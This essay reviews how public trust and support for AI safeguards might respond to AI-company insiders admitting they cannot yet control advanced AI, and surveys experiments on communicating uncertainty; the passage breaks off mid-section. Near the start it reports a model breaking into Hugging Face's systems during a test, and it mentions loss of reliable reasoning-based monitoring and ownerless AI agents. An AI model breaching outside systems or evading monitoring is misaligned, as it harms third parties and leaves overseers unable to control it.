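# How Expert Admissions of Unpreparedness Affect Public Support for AI Safeguards

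## What counts as an admission of unpreparedness

An admission of unpreparedness is a statement by someone with expertise or responsibility that they, their organisation or their field cannot yet manage a danger. Health officials have made such statements early in epidemics, and engineers have made them after accidents. In September 2026, several current or former employees or leaders of companies that develop advanced AI made them about their own work.

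People who hear an insider admit to being unprepared might want safeguards, meaning binding rules or technical requirements such as independent testing, incident reporting, powers to shut a system down or a pause. They might instead stop trusting the company, or decide that nobody can change the outcome and stop thinking about it. Nobody seems to have tested this by showing a real insider's admission about AI to a random half of a sample and comparing the two halves' answers. Any prediction therefore relies on related research, and it helps to know exactly what the insiders said.

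### The statements of September 2026

In July, OpenAI disclosed that during a test one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, 1,324 employees of AI companies (the count given on Simon Willison's weblog) signed an open letter asking the US government to help pace AI development.

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" for companies to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Scaling means training AI on ever more computing power. Alignment, in his words, is getting the AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. Monitoring means checking what a system is doing. OpenAI does this chiefly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, a method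 Pachocki said the company can rely on less and less. He hedged his claim about scaling, since "maximum speed" and "much longer" leave room for the view that today's pace is tolerable for a while.

Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote; they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). He told Axios, for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares there would have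 vested, though he kept equity in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but worried that the pressure to race would make it do so.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within about a day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...", and the company was not clearly on track to solve the problem. Retellings often omit two details reported in City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Hubinger stressed that the risk from current models remains low, and Anthropic answered Coxon by pointing to "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry".

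The phrase "no plan" also needs careful reading. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote in a thread posted in a personal capacity that developers have methods that nudge AIs towards better behaviour but nothing that can "robustly align them". Insofar as a plan exists, he said, it is to make AIs good enough at alignment work that they can align their successors better than people can align today's systems. Pachocki described much the same hope. These researchers have ideas to try, but they lack a plan they would vouch for.

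The fourth statement is the narrowest. It concerns one missing procedure, though out of context it could be read as admitting that OpenAI has no AI safety policy at all. Asked about a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said, "Right now we don't have one, and that's the big issue," in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that OpenAI was not alone in this, and Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) found no such process in the White House's framework, no federal law on the matter and no formal industry process. Insiders can also overstate unpreparedness, as well as understate it. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, and OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice. The Next Web's *OpenAI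 confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed this out when the company said that neither it nor the field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment.

### What separates an admission from its neighbours

A risk warning is a claim that a danger exists or is grave. An admission of unpreparedness adds the claim that the people responsible for handling the danger are not ready for it. Hubinger's remark that AI could kill all humans is only a warning, because an astronomer could say the same of asteroids while believing that space agencies were prepared for them.

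A numerical forecast puts a probability on the danger, which is different from admitting unpreparedness. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is one such forecast, and it was a personal estimate, not a company one, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming that alignment research makes no further progress. He lowered it without claiming that anyone had the problem under control.

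Scientific uncertainty is harder to distinguish from an admission of unpreparedness, because insiders often express both together. Pachocki wrote that his field has no satisfactory theory of generalisation, meaning how a model will behave in situations unlike its training. That alone doesn't admit unpreparedness, since an engineer who doesn't know how much rain will fall next winter may still have built a dyke that would hold back any plausible flood. Pachocki did admit it when he added that no lab's methods are good enough for the speed at which the labs are moving.

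Expert dissent requires at least two experts who disagree. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher Transformer also described, left his job in AI safety because he thinks current strategies will be enough to keep AI under human control. People who see both his view and Hubinger's post learn that experts disagree, and that may well have a separate effect on them.

People who apologise accept blame for something they did or failed to do. Hubinger accepted none on Anthropic's behalf. Ball, however, apologised at the end of Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* for his personal failure to write seriously enough about "self-sovereign" AI agents, programs that would pay for their own computing power and answer to no owner. The essay came out shortly before Pachocki's. Several people followed him. Seth Lazar, who had been a prominent sceptic, wrote that people like him had been wrong about the risk of losing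 control of AI. The LessWrong post *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* collected his passage with others under the heading "Mea Culpa Cascade". Lazar was correcting his own past judgement, which is a separate matter from whether the labs can manage the risk.

Coxon's case only just fits the definition. Most of what he wrote is accusation and warning, and much of it reports what other people believe. For example, Calcalist reported his claim that executives and senior researchers may sound measured in public while expressing greater fear in private. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who said that Coxon was not even blowing the whistle, since he revealed nothing that was not already public. Coxon comes nearest to an admission when he asks his former colleagues whether they want to start training a superintelligent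 system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". He also has the expertise and was partly responsible until that day.

| Statement | What is not yet under control | What else the speaker mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's reply | Alignment of superintelligence, at Anthropic | Risk warning, numerical forecast, defence of his employer's effort |
| Pachocki's essay | Alignment and monitoring, at every lab | Scientific uncertainty, a call for mandatory safety bars |
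| Ball's remark to Axios | Public reporting of serious incidents, at OpenAI and elsewhere | Little else |
| Ball's essay in Hyperdimensional | Tracing AI agents to someone responsible, across society | Prediction that such agents are inevitable, apology |
| Coxon's posts | Superintelligence, at two companies (mostly by implication) | Accusation, risk warning, resignation |

Hubinger's post included a warning, a forecast and an admission in a few short sentences. If public opinion shifted after it, researchers could not tell from the shift alone which of the three was responsible.

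### What an admission might change

Trust is the easiest outcome to muddle because listeners may trust or distrust the statement, the speaker, the speaker's company, AI research as a field, and the government that would have to write the rules. Their trust in the speaker depends on how they judge the speaker's competence, integrity and benevolence.

A journalist at The Next Web credited Hubinger with speaking "honestly rather than pretending the problem is handled" in his post, and in the same article described Anthropic as having no plan and no path to one. A reader who accepts both points thinks better of Hubinger's integrity and worse of Anthropic's competence. That reader's answer would be less favorable if a pollster asked "Do you trust Anthropic to develop AI safely?", but might be more favorable if the pollster asked whether Anthropic's researchers tell the truth about risk.

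Fatalism, the belief that action is pointless because nobody can change the outcome, can rise alongside either kind of trust. Support for safeguards is whether a person favours or opposes a rule, while salience is how high the issue ranks among their priorities. The two often differ. Someone may tell pollsters they favour mandatory safety tests but never think about them when voting. An admission that raised salience without changing support could still matter a good deal to a legislator.

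### How survey experiments measure an effect

A poll taken after 8 September can show what people think but not why. A survey experiment gives better evidence of the cause. Researchers recruit, say, 2,000 adults, randomly assign each to read one of two texts, then ask everyone the same questions. The people who do not get the message under study form the control group. Because assignment is random, the two groups are similar on average in age, politics and prior worry about AI, so researchers can attribute a difference in their answers to the text, within the limits of sampling error.

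The effect size is how much the message changed people's answers. If 57% of the control group and 62% of the message group support mandatory testing, the effect is five percentage points. When answers fall on a scale, researchers often divide the difference in averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread, and call the result *d*. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, a shift from 5.0 to 5.3 gives *d* = 0.2, which most social scientists would call small. Small effects are hard to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 people in each group and opinion split about evenly, chance alone will often produce a gap of three or four points. A team would need close to 10,000 people per group to reliably detect a true effect of two points.

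A ceiling effect occurs when answers are already so high that they can barely rise. If 80% of the control group already favours a rule, no message can add more than 20 points, and the remaining fifth are probably the hardest people to persuade. A tiny effect may then reflect the lack of room more than the weakness of the message. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by asking about salience or about trade-offs, such as whether people would still support the rule if it delayed new medicines.

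The choice of control group matters even more for admissions. If one group reads Hubinger's whole post and the other reads nothing, any difference between them could come entirely from the talk of extinction or the 10% figure, rather than from the admission that there is no plan. A better design would give the control group the same post without the sentence about the plan. Even then, because the post had 100 million views, many people in the control group would already have encountered the message, which would shrink the measured difference.

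### From hearing an admission to wanting rules

An admission should raise support for safeguards if a listener takes four steps:

1. The listener believes the speaker.
2. The listener concludes that the danger is poorly managed.
3. The listener still thinks that something can be done. This is an efficacy belief: that a protective step would work and that people are able to take it.
4. The listener therefore wants government to act.

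If 70% of listeners take the first of the four steps, and 70% of those remaining take each later step, only about 24% take all four (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and some of those already wanted regulation. These figures are invented, but they show why a statement that shocks nearly everyone could still shift policy opinion only a little.

In September 2026, some people dropped out at each step. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that sceptics have long seen the companies' warnings as a way to make their products seem all-powerful, and anyone who holds that view won't believe the warnings. People persuaded by Anthropic's reply that its safeguards are strong won't conclude that the danger is poorly managed. Forlini thought Coxon's posts were more likely to create anxiety than change because they proposed nothing the public or regulators could take up. Pachocki did propose mandatory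 safety bars, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Ball gave his readers mixed signals by calling self-sovereign AI inevitable and then warning that loss of control was possible "if we do not act". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the last step, saying America could not pause because China would not.

Senator Bernie Sanders's response comes close to showing an admission leading to support for safeguards. He said that the people building the technology "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity" and promised a bill to pause AI development. But Sanders had called for AI safeguards before Coxon resigned, so the admission gave him an argument but may not have changed his view. He also cited the warning, not the lack of a plan.

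Some people support government action without accepting every claim about AI's dangers. The computer scientist Cal Newport rejected the extinction claim and does not believe that AI agents of the present kind can become superintelligent on their own. But he accepted the evidence of recklessness, and in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* he told readers they should be angry at the companies and suggested that it might be Congress's turn to act. Some of his commenters responded differently. One felt appalled but powerless, with no faith that the current administration would step in, and another suspected the big labs of wanting regulation in order to keep smaller rivals out. In Britain, the politician Darren Jones wrote to the prime minister and the heads of the UN and the OECD that opinions ranged from "the end of humanity" to "marketing hype", and that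 governments must step in either way.

Insiders can also reach lawmakers directly. Coxon was due to testify before the New York City Council on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The council was weighing a package of AI bills, and its members can act on what he says whether or not their voters' opinions have changed.

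## Saying how much is unknown

An insider's admission can change minds only if people believe the insider. They may doubt someone who admits ignorance, because people find speakers more persuasive when they sound sure, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Or they may take the openness as a sign of honesty. Both reactions occur, often within one audience. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which officials gave a range instead of a single figure for an environmental health risk. Between 25% and 49% of participants took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

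Most of this research concerns facts that experts know only roughly, such as the unemployment rate. An insider who says nobody can yet control a technology is admitting something different, so the findings need testing before anyone applies them to AI.

### A range or a vague sentence

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing one figure: the number of unemployed people in the UK, the number of tigers left in India, or the rise in global temperature. The control group read only the estimate, for instance that 1,484,000 people were unemployed. Another group also read a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". The remaining participants read no range, only that there was "some uncertainty around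 this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower".

The vague sentence reduced trust in the number far more than the range did. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 in the control group and 4.31 among those who saw the range, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who read the vague sentence, it was 3.51 (*d* = 0.75). The vague sentence had a smaller effect on trust in the source, in this case the writers of the report. That trust averaged 4.55 in the control group, 4.58 with the range and 4.19 with the vague sentence (*d* = 0.28).

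The team then varied the wording and the topic, and two of the results bear on AI. In one experiment, they changed how much uncertainty the text expressed by saying the figure could be "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower, or by making the range half or twice as wide. Participants perceived about the same amount of uncertainty each time. In another experiment, expressing uncertainty in numbers sometimes lowered trust. Participants read a news story saying that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding a range in brackets after that estimate did not detectably lower trust. But when the story gave only the range ("between 17,000 and 215,000") or wrote "±99,000" after the figure, trust in the number fell by about a third of a standard deviation, as much as it did with the vague sentence.

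The fifth experiment took place on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Visitors saw one of three versions of a story on unemployment, with the rate given as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 people who answered a short survey, neither addition changed trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because the participants were volunteers, nearly three-quarters of them men, and they already rated the statisticians above 5 out of 7. The experiment also tested the word "estimated" rather than the vague sentence, and readers in the earlier experiments had barely registered that word as a sign of uncertainty.

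In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison early in the pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries, including Mexico and South Korea. Everyone read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Some also read the range, 10% to 34%, and others read the vague sentence. The pattern was the same, but the effects were smaller. The vague sentence lowered trust in the people behind the number by only 0.12 points on the seven-point scale, a drop the team could detect only by pooling all 12 countries.

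Insiders mostly talk about the future, and a second study by the same team tested how people respond to forecasts. The team told 2,309 British adults either how many people had died of COVID-19 each day in the past week or how many deaths a day experts expected in the coming week. People thought the forecast was less certain than the current figure, but they trusted neither the forecast nor the forecasters any less. The comparison was imperfect because the team used real figures, and the forecast had a much wider range.

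The figures below are changes in trust, in standard deviations, compared with people who read no statement of uncertainty.

| Study | Trust in the number, range added | Trust in the number, vague sentence added | Trust in the source, range added | Trust in the source, vague sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures, four British experiments pooled | −0.15 | −0.55 | −0.03 (may be chance) | −0.21 |
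| COVID-19 hospital care, 12 countries | −0.11 | −0.19 | No detectable change | −0.09 |
| COVID-19 deaths, Britain | No detectable change | −0.25 | No detectable change | No detectable change |

In these experiments, neither team ever found that a statement of uncertainty raised trust in experts, though being open about what they don't know seems to do them little harm.

### Uncertainty with and without limits

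One well-known study did find that stating uncertainty can raise trust. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, showed a representative sample of 1,174 American adults a prediction that global warming would raise the oceans by about four feet in the next hundred years. Some people read only that, some also read a worst case of seven feet, and some also read both the worst case and a best case of one foot. Giving both ends, which the researchers call "fully bounded" uncertainty, raised the share of people reporting high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points over the single estimate, according to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019). Adding only the worst case brought no such gain.

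Half the respondents then also read that storm surge could make the effects of sea level rise worse in unpredictable ways. Adding this uncertainty, which nobody can put limits on, eliminated the gain. The share reporting high trust was 4.9 percentage points lower than among people who had read only the single estimate, and the pattern held across education levels and political parties.

It is easy to read too much into that figure. Howe and colleagues say in their abstract that the unbounded statement eliminated the benefit of the range, not that it left scientists worse off than if they had said nothing. The study also divided participants among six combinations (three predictions, each with or without the storm surge statement), with roughly 200 people in each. In groups that size, chance alone often produces gaps of several points. The study is better evidence that the two kinds of uncertainty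 have different effects than it is of how large either effect is.

*Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* also reports a result that matters for safeguards. People who read the full range thought sea level rise was a more serious problem than those who read the single estimate, even though the range included a milder outcome that could have reassured them.

### Trusting the speaker, declining the product

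Trust in a speaker and acceptance of what the speaker offers can move in opposite directions. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of the health authorities. The team registered its plans in advance (Aarhus University, *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*), which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

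That trade-off is awkward for a health authority, which wants people vaccinated. An insider who thinks AI development should slow down doesn't face it, because a listener who becomes warier of advanced AI and more trusting of the person warning about it has two reasons to support safeguards. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Hubinger was talking about his own employer's product, while the health authorities in these experiments were talking about somebody else's.

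The direction of the effect also depends on what the uncertainty is about. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, studied 6,489 people's reactions to evidence that eye protection helps to prevent COVID-19. A cue that this evidence was weak led people to find the information less trustworthy and make less use of it. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* reports similar trials in Norway and the United States, where stating the uncertainty made people less likely to say they would wear glasses during a surge in cases. Trust in the information fell in Norway for one version of the message, but not clearly in the US.

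Scientists in the sea level study were uncertain how bad the danger would be, while those in the eyewear studies were uncertain whether the protection worked. "We do not know how to control this" can be taken either way. Some people may conclude that the danger is greater than the companies have admitted. Others may conclude that safety tests can't be worth much if the people writing them don't know what a safe system looks like, and so could become less supportive of mandatory testing. That reasoning should weaken support for a pause less, because a pause doesn't depend on knowing how to control the technology.

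### Four kinds of uncertainty

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, tried to explain why experiments on uncertainty disagree so often. They collected 48 publications covering 68 experiments and 38,947 participants, and sorted the messages into four kinds:

- **Deficient uncertainty** is a known gap in knowledge, as in "much remains unknown and more research is still needed".
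- **Technical uncertainty** is a quantity such as a range, a probability or a margin of error.
- **Scientific uncertainty** is the standing possibility that future research will overturn even the best current understanding.
- **Consensus uncertainty** is disagreement among experts or between pieces of evidence.

Consensus uncertainty, or disagreement among experts, accounted for most of the harm to beliefs and credibility, and the reviewers found no case in which it helped. Disagreement among AI experts is therefore a separate problem from admitting ignorance. The reviewers concluded that technical uncertainty had either positive effects or none, but their summary of the studies includes a partial exception. In 1995 experiments by the risk researchers Johnson and Slovic, giving ranges for chemical hazards raised trust but lowered people's view of the source's expertise.

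Results for deficient uncertainty were mixed. In a study of tap water, admitting a gap in knowledge made people more inclined to act on the message. Among 1,082 participants reading about cancer research, such caveats reduced fatalism. But in a representative sample of 2,701 people reading about vaccines, messages that combined deficient and scientific uncertainty lowered credibility and support, especially among more literate participants. The reviewers could say little about scientific uncertainty on its own because it had been studied too little. They also warned that many of the experiments were very small.

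*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and grouped deficient and scientific uncertainty as epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty slightly raised credibility (*d* = 0.09) and did not detectably change attitudes. Technical uncertainty left credibility unchanged and made attitudes slightly less favorable (*d* = −0.15), which seems to contradict Gustafson and Rice. Part of the conflict may come from how the two reviews classified messages. Gustafson and Rice counted "it could be somewhat higher or lower" as deficient uncertainty, while Guo and colleagues gave almost the same sentence as an example of technical uncertainty. If the most damaging wording in this literature is classified differently in each review, the category averages will differ too.

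*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) examined only trust in the speaker. It found no overall effect across 28 studies, 23 of which had found none individually. The result was the same for the seven studies without major design flaws. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, the plan for a large American experiment, is slightly more favourable, describing the average effect on trust in science as positive but highly dependent on context. Nobody who has pooled the evidence reports a large average loss of trust in the speaker.

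The statements of September 2026 don't all fit the same category. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a probability, so it counts as technical uncertainty. Pachocki's remark that his field lacks a satisfactory theory of how models generalise is a clear case of deficient uncertainty. "We do not yet have a plan" is also closest to deficient uncertainty, because it names a known gap and "yet" implies that somebody might fill it. Ball's remark that OpenAI had no formal policy for reporting incidents doesn't fit any of the four categories, because he was certain that the policy did not exist.

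### A missing fact and a missing ability

Ball's case exposes a weakness in the whole comparison. A statistician who says that unemployment could be somewhat higher or lower is weakening her own claim, but Hubinger did not weaken his when he said flatly that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. A listener who is drawn to confident speakers has no reason to rate him lower for it. His statement instead undercuts the impression that the company has the problem under control.

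In the British experiments, the vague sentence reduced trust in the number it was attached to much more than trust in the people who produced the number. In an exploratory analysis, van der Bles and colleagues also found that the loss of trust was explained by how uncertain the number seemed to people. If something similar happens with AI, a researcher who admits that companies can't control their systems would greatly weaken people's belief in that control but lose only a little trust personally. That would be a good result for someone hoping to build support for safeguards. The experimenters didn't test this, though, because their texts contained a figure rather than a promise such as a company's claim that it can control its systems.

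The bigger difference is responsibility, because an AI company is building the thing it says it cannot yet control, while government statisticians don't cause unemployment and climate scientists don't cause sea levels to rise. *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty*, a paper on personalised nutrition, summarises earlier work suggesting that people accept uncertainty in the science of managing a risk more readily than they accept government inaction. Where trust is already low, they may see disclosure as a lack of accountability rather than as openness. The same summary offers some support for candour, since people were more likely to mistrust denials of uncertainty and claims of absolute safety than admissions of uncertainty. An insider at an AI company should expect people to judge their competence more harshly than a statistician's, more because the insider is admitting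 a failing than because of the uncertainty.

Most of these experiments asked only whether the source was "trustworthy", which combines competence, integrity and benevolence, so they may miss a change in perceived competence. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* points out that admitting uncertainty could raise perceived integrity and lower perceived competence, as Johnson and Slovic found, and that the two changes could cancel out. The BBC experiment offers some evidence against this, though its visitors were judging respected officials on a routine figure. They rated the statisticians' competence and trustworthiness separately. Neither rating changed, and people who gave a high score on one mostly gave a high score on the other.

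The experiments also used uncontentious settings. In most of the experiments in Dries and colleagues' meta-analysis, the communicator was fictional, so participants had no history with the speaker and no reason to suspect a motive. Van der Bles and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested emotionally charged subjects such as a person's own cancer, and human extinction is a more charged subject than tiger numbers. Researchers in this field usually ask about trust, belief or personal behaviour, and seldom about support for regulation.

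### "We do not know how to control this" against "more than 10 per cent"

If an AI researcher says only, "We do not know how to control this," the statement gives no number or limits, so it resembles the vague sentence in the British experiments and the storm surge statement in the American one. For trust in the researcher, the pooled estimates range from a fall of about 0.2 standard deviations, in van der Bles and colleagues' British experiments, to a rise of about 0.1, in Guo and colleagues' meta-analysis. Both effects are small enough that a survey of ordinary size could miss them. For confidence that the technology is under control, the nearest comparison is the loss of trust in the number, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.55 standard deviations, but even that comparison is loose, for the reasons above.

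If people respond more to the presence of uncertainty than to its size, as the experiment on "slightly" and "a lot" suggests, they may not distinguish "we have partial methods that we don't fully trust", which is roughly what Marks described, from "we have nothing". A researcher who wants the public to grasp how unprepared the field is would have to give them some scale to judge it by. Filler, Barkela and colleagues (2026), in *Dealing With Uncertain Futures*, reviewed research on forecasts and models and concluded that lay people handle uncertainty best when experts express it in numbers, such as probabilities.

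On most of this evidence, saying "more than 10% within a decade" should lose Hubinger little or no personal trust, but it may not gain him any because it lacks the features of the format that worked. In the sea level study, people responded well to a best guess with a limit on each side, and a worst case alone did not have that effect. "More than 10%" gives a lower limit but no upper limit or best guess. It is closer to the unemployment story that gave a range without a central estimate, which lowered trust in the number. On this evidence, a researcher would do better to say something like "about 15%, and I'd be surprised if it were below 5% or above 40%" (figures invented for illustration).

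The source of the number matters too. The statisticians' ranges came from surveys and known sampling error, and the sea level range was attributed to scientists in general, but Hubinger's figure was his personal judgement. Listeners might take it as precise information or as a guess. None of these experiments tested a personal estimate of the chance of human extinction.

The more important difference between the two statements is in the information they give, not in how they affect trust. A numerical forecast leaves out whether anyone is ready, while a bare admission of unpreparedness leaves out how much that matters. The forecast should therefore do more to make the danger seem serious, and the admission should do more to show that it is poorly managed.

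Hubinger's post had both a number and an admission. The number might not keep the admission from sounding vague, because in the storm surge study the unlimited uncertainty cancelled the benefit of the limited kind when people read them together. That was one study on one topic, and the extra sentence was about unpredictable weather. It still suggests that the effect of such a post may not equal the sum of the effects of its parts.

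People's existing views will also shape the reaction. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) found that communicating uncertainty made people trust evidence less if it matched their beliefs and more if it contradicted them. Similarly, in a British trial of vaccine messages described by the Harvard School of Public Health, people who were neutral or negative about the vaccine found messages slightly more trustworthy when they were rewritten to give a balanced account of benefits, risks and unknowns. Someone who thinks fears about AI are overblown might therefore be more receptive to a hedged estimate than to Coxon's charge that the companies are "gambling with our lives", while people who are already alarmed might find the same estimate too weak.

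The comparison so far covers only first reactions, but openness may also help later, when events go badly. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read an invented health authority's statement that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to heart muscle inflammation. When the evidence changed, the authority kept more trust if it had been open about its uncertainty at the start. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a similar experiment by Batteux and colleagues, in which a vaccine turned out to work less well than a government representative had said. Trust in the representative generally fell, but less among people who had first heard an uncertain message. In a two-stage experiment with 2,165 people, Stedtnitz and colleagues also found that giving a range did little harm at first and softened the reaction to bad news afterwards.

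If these results about bad news carry over to serious AI incidents, a company whose researchers had said beforehand that they lacked full control would lose less trust than one that had offered only reassurance. The public heard both kinds of statement from Anthropic in September 2026, and after an incident people would probably judge the company by whichever one they remembered.

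## Admitting a failing

The experiments on uncertainty mostly don't involve blame, but an insider who says there is no plan can hardly avoid it. Research on self-criticism is closer to that situation, although the confessions it covers are mild, such as a psychologist's doubts about an old study.

Much of this research uses a questionnaire that Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) introduced in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*. People rate an expert on 14 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as competent and incompetent or honest and dishonest. The ratings give separate scores for expertise, integrity and benevolence.

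A year later the same three psychologists published *Disclose your flaws!*, an experiment of this kind. People thought a science blogger who admitted an error was less expert than one who didn't, but more honest and better-intentioned. Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, point out that the blogger had only overstated a conclusion when writing for the public, not made a mistake in the research. They wanted to know what happens when researchers doubt their own work.

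### Self-criticism with and without a promise to change

In Altenmüller and colleagues' first study, 337 German speakers read an invented interview with a psychologist, Dr Romberg, about one of his old experiments. Without being asked, he said either that he now doubted the findings because the study had weaknesses, or that he had no doubts because it had no weaknesses. The interviewer then raised reforms being discussed in psychology, such as publishing data and registering study plans in advance. Romberg said he would adopt none, some or many of them.

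Participants gave the self-critical Romberg a higher combined score for integrity and benevolence. Their ratings of his expertise and of the credibility of his future research did not detectably change. The team suspected that he did not lose perceived expertise, as the blogger had, because he criticised the old study in the light of his "current methodological knowledge", which implied that he had learned something since. The blogger's carelessness, by contrast, might just as easily happen again.

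The reforms mattered far more. On a six-point scale, ratings of Romberg's integrity and benevolence averaged about 3.6 when he refused to change anything, and between 4.8 and 5 when he promised some or many reforms. Ratings were not clearly higher when he promised many reforms than when he promised some.

This design compared self-criticism only with a claim that the study had no weaknesses, so the gap might have come entirely from people disliking the boast. The second study, about another invented psychologist, Dr Kugler, therefore added a version in which he said nothing either way. The 288 participants rated his integrity and benevolence at 4.23 on average when he called his findings definite, 4.79 when he said nothing and 5.00 when he voiced doubts. Their average ratings of his expertise were 4.56, 5.10 and 5.14. The boast did clearly worse than the other two, but the difference between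 self-criticism and silence was not statistically significant.

So the evidence that self-criticism earns trust is weaker than the first study suggested, because people were punishing certainty. But a promise to change did seem to earn some trust. In the other half of the second study, a third psychologist scored 4.98 for integrity and benevolence when he said he would adopt the reforms, 4.38 when he was undecided and 4.03 when he refused.

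The participants were not typical of the wider public. The team recruited them through mailing lists and social networks, and in the second study 90% were students or graduates and 81% were women. Such a group may know more about how science works, and so be more forgiving of a scientist's second thoughts.

### Trusting the scientist and doubting the research

*The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) examines the same question by looking at a speaker's character. Intellectual humility is the awareness that one's knowledge and beliefs may be limited or wrong. In one experiment, 317 people read about Susan Moore, an invented scientist looking for treatments for long COVID. In one version, a colleague said she was "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something", and in another, a colleague said she was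 "not afraid to assert what she knows". A neutral version had neither remark.

On a seven-point scale, trust in Moore averaged 6.43 when she came across as humble, 6.17 in the neutral version and 5.62 when she came across as overconfident. The gap between humble and neutral could be due to chance. It was larger and statistically significant in the next experiment (6.46 against 5.98), in which 369 people read about a psychologist who studied conversations between political opponents. In both experiments, overconfidence lowered trust more than humility raised it, which is similar to what Altenmüller and colleagues found. Across all three experiments of this type, the description of the scientist affected ratings of benevolence most and ratings of expertise least.

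In these experiments, however, participants learned of the scientist's humility from someone else's praise rather than from the scientist admitting a failing, and praise is more flattering.

In Koetke and colleagues' last experiment, a census-matched sample of 679 people read an interview with a scientist about the benefits of taking a break from social media. In one version, the scientist expressed personal humility, for example by sharing credit or describing a change of mind. In the second, the scientist explained the limits of the study's methods, and in the third, the limits of its results. The fourth version was neutral.

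Trust in the scientist hardly differed between interviews. It averaged 6.05 in the neutral interview and between 6.15 and 6.28 in the others, and the overall difference fell just short of statistical significance. Because scores were already above 6 out of 7, a ceiling effect may have hidden a small gain. Belief in the research was lower when the scientist explained the limits of the methods (5.02) or the results (4.89) than in the neutral interview (5.39). When the scientist showed personal humility, belief was about the same as in the neutral interview, at 5.32.

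Koetke and colleagues call this a backfire, though an insider who wants people to doubt a company's control over AI would welcome it. It also matters what the speaker is humble about. "I used to be more confident about this than I am now" expresses personal humility, which on this evidence would do little to change people's minds about the technology. "Our methods don't work well enough yet" admits a failing in the technology itself.

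### Bad news about a whole field

In the 2010s, large projects repeated published psychology experiments and often failed to get the same results. Psychologists said so openly, which was something like an industry-wide admission of a failing. *Replicability, Open Science, and a Pandemic* (Wingen, 2022) reprints five studies, which Wingen first published with Berkessel and Englich in 2020, on how this news affected public trust.

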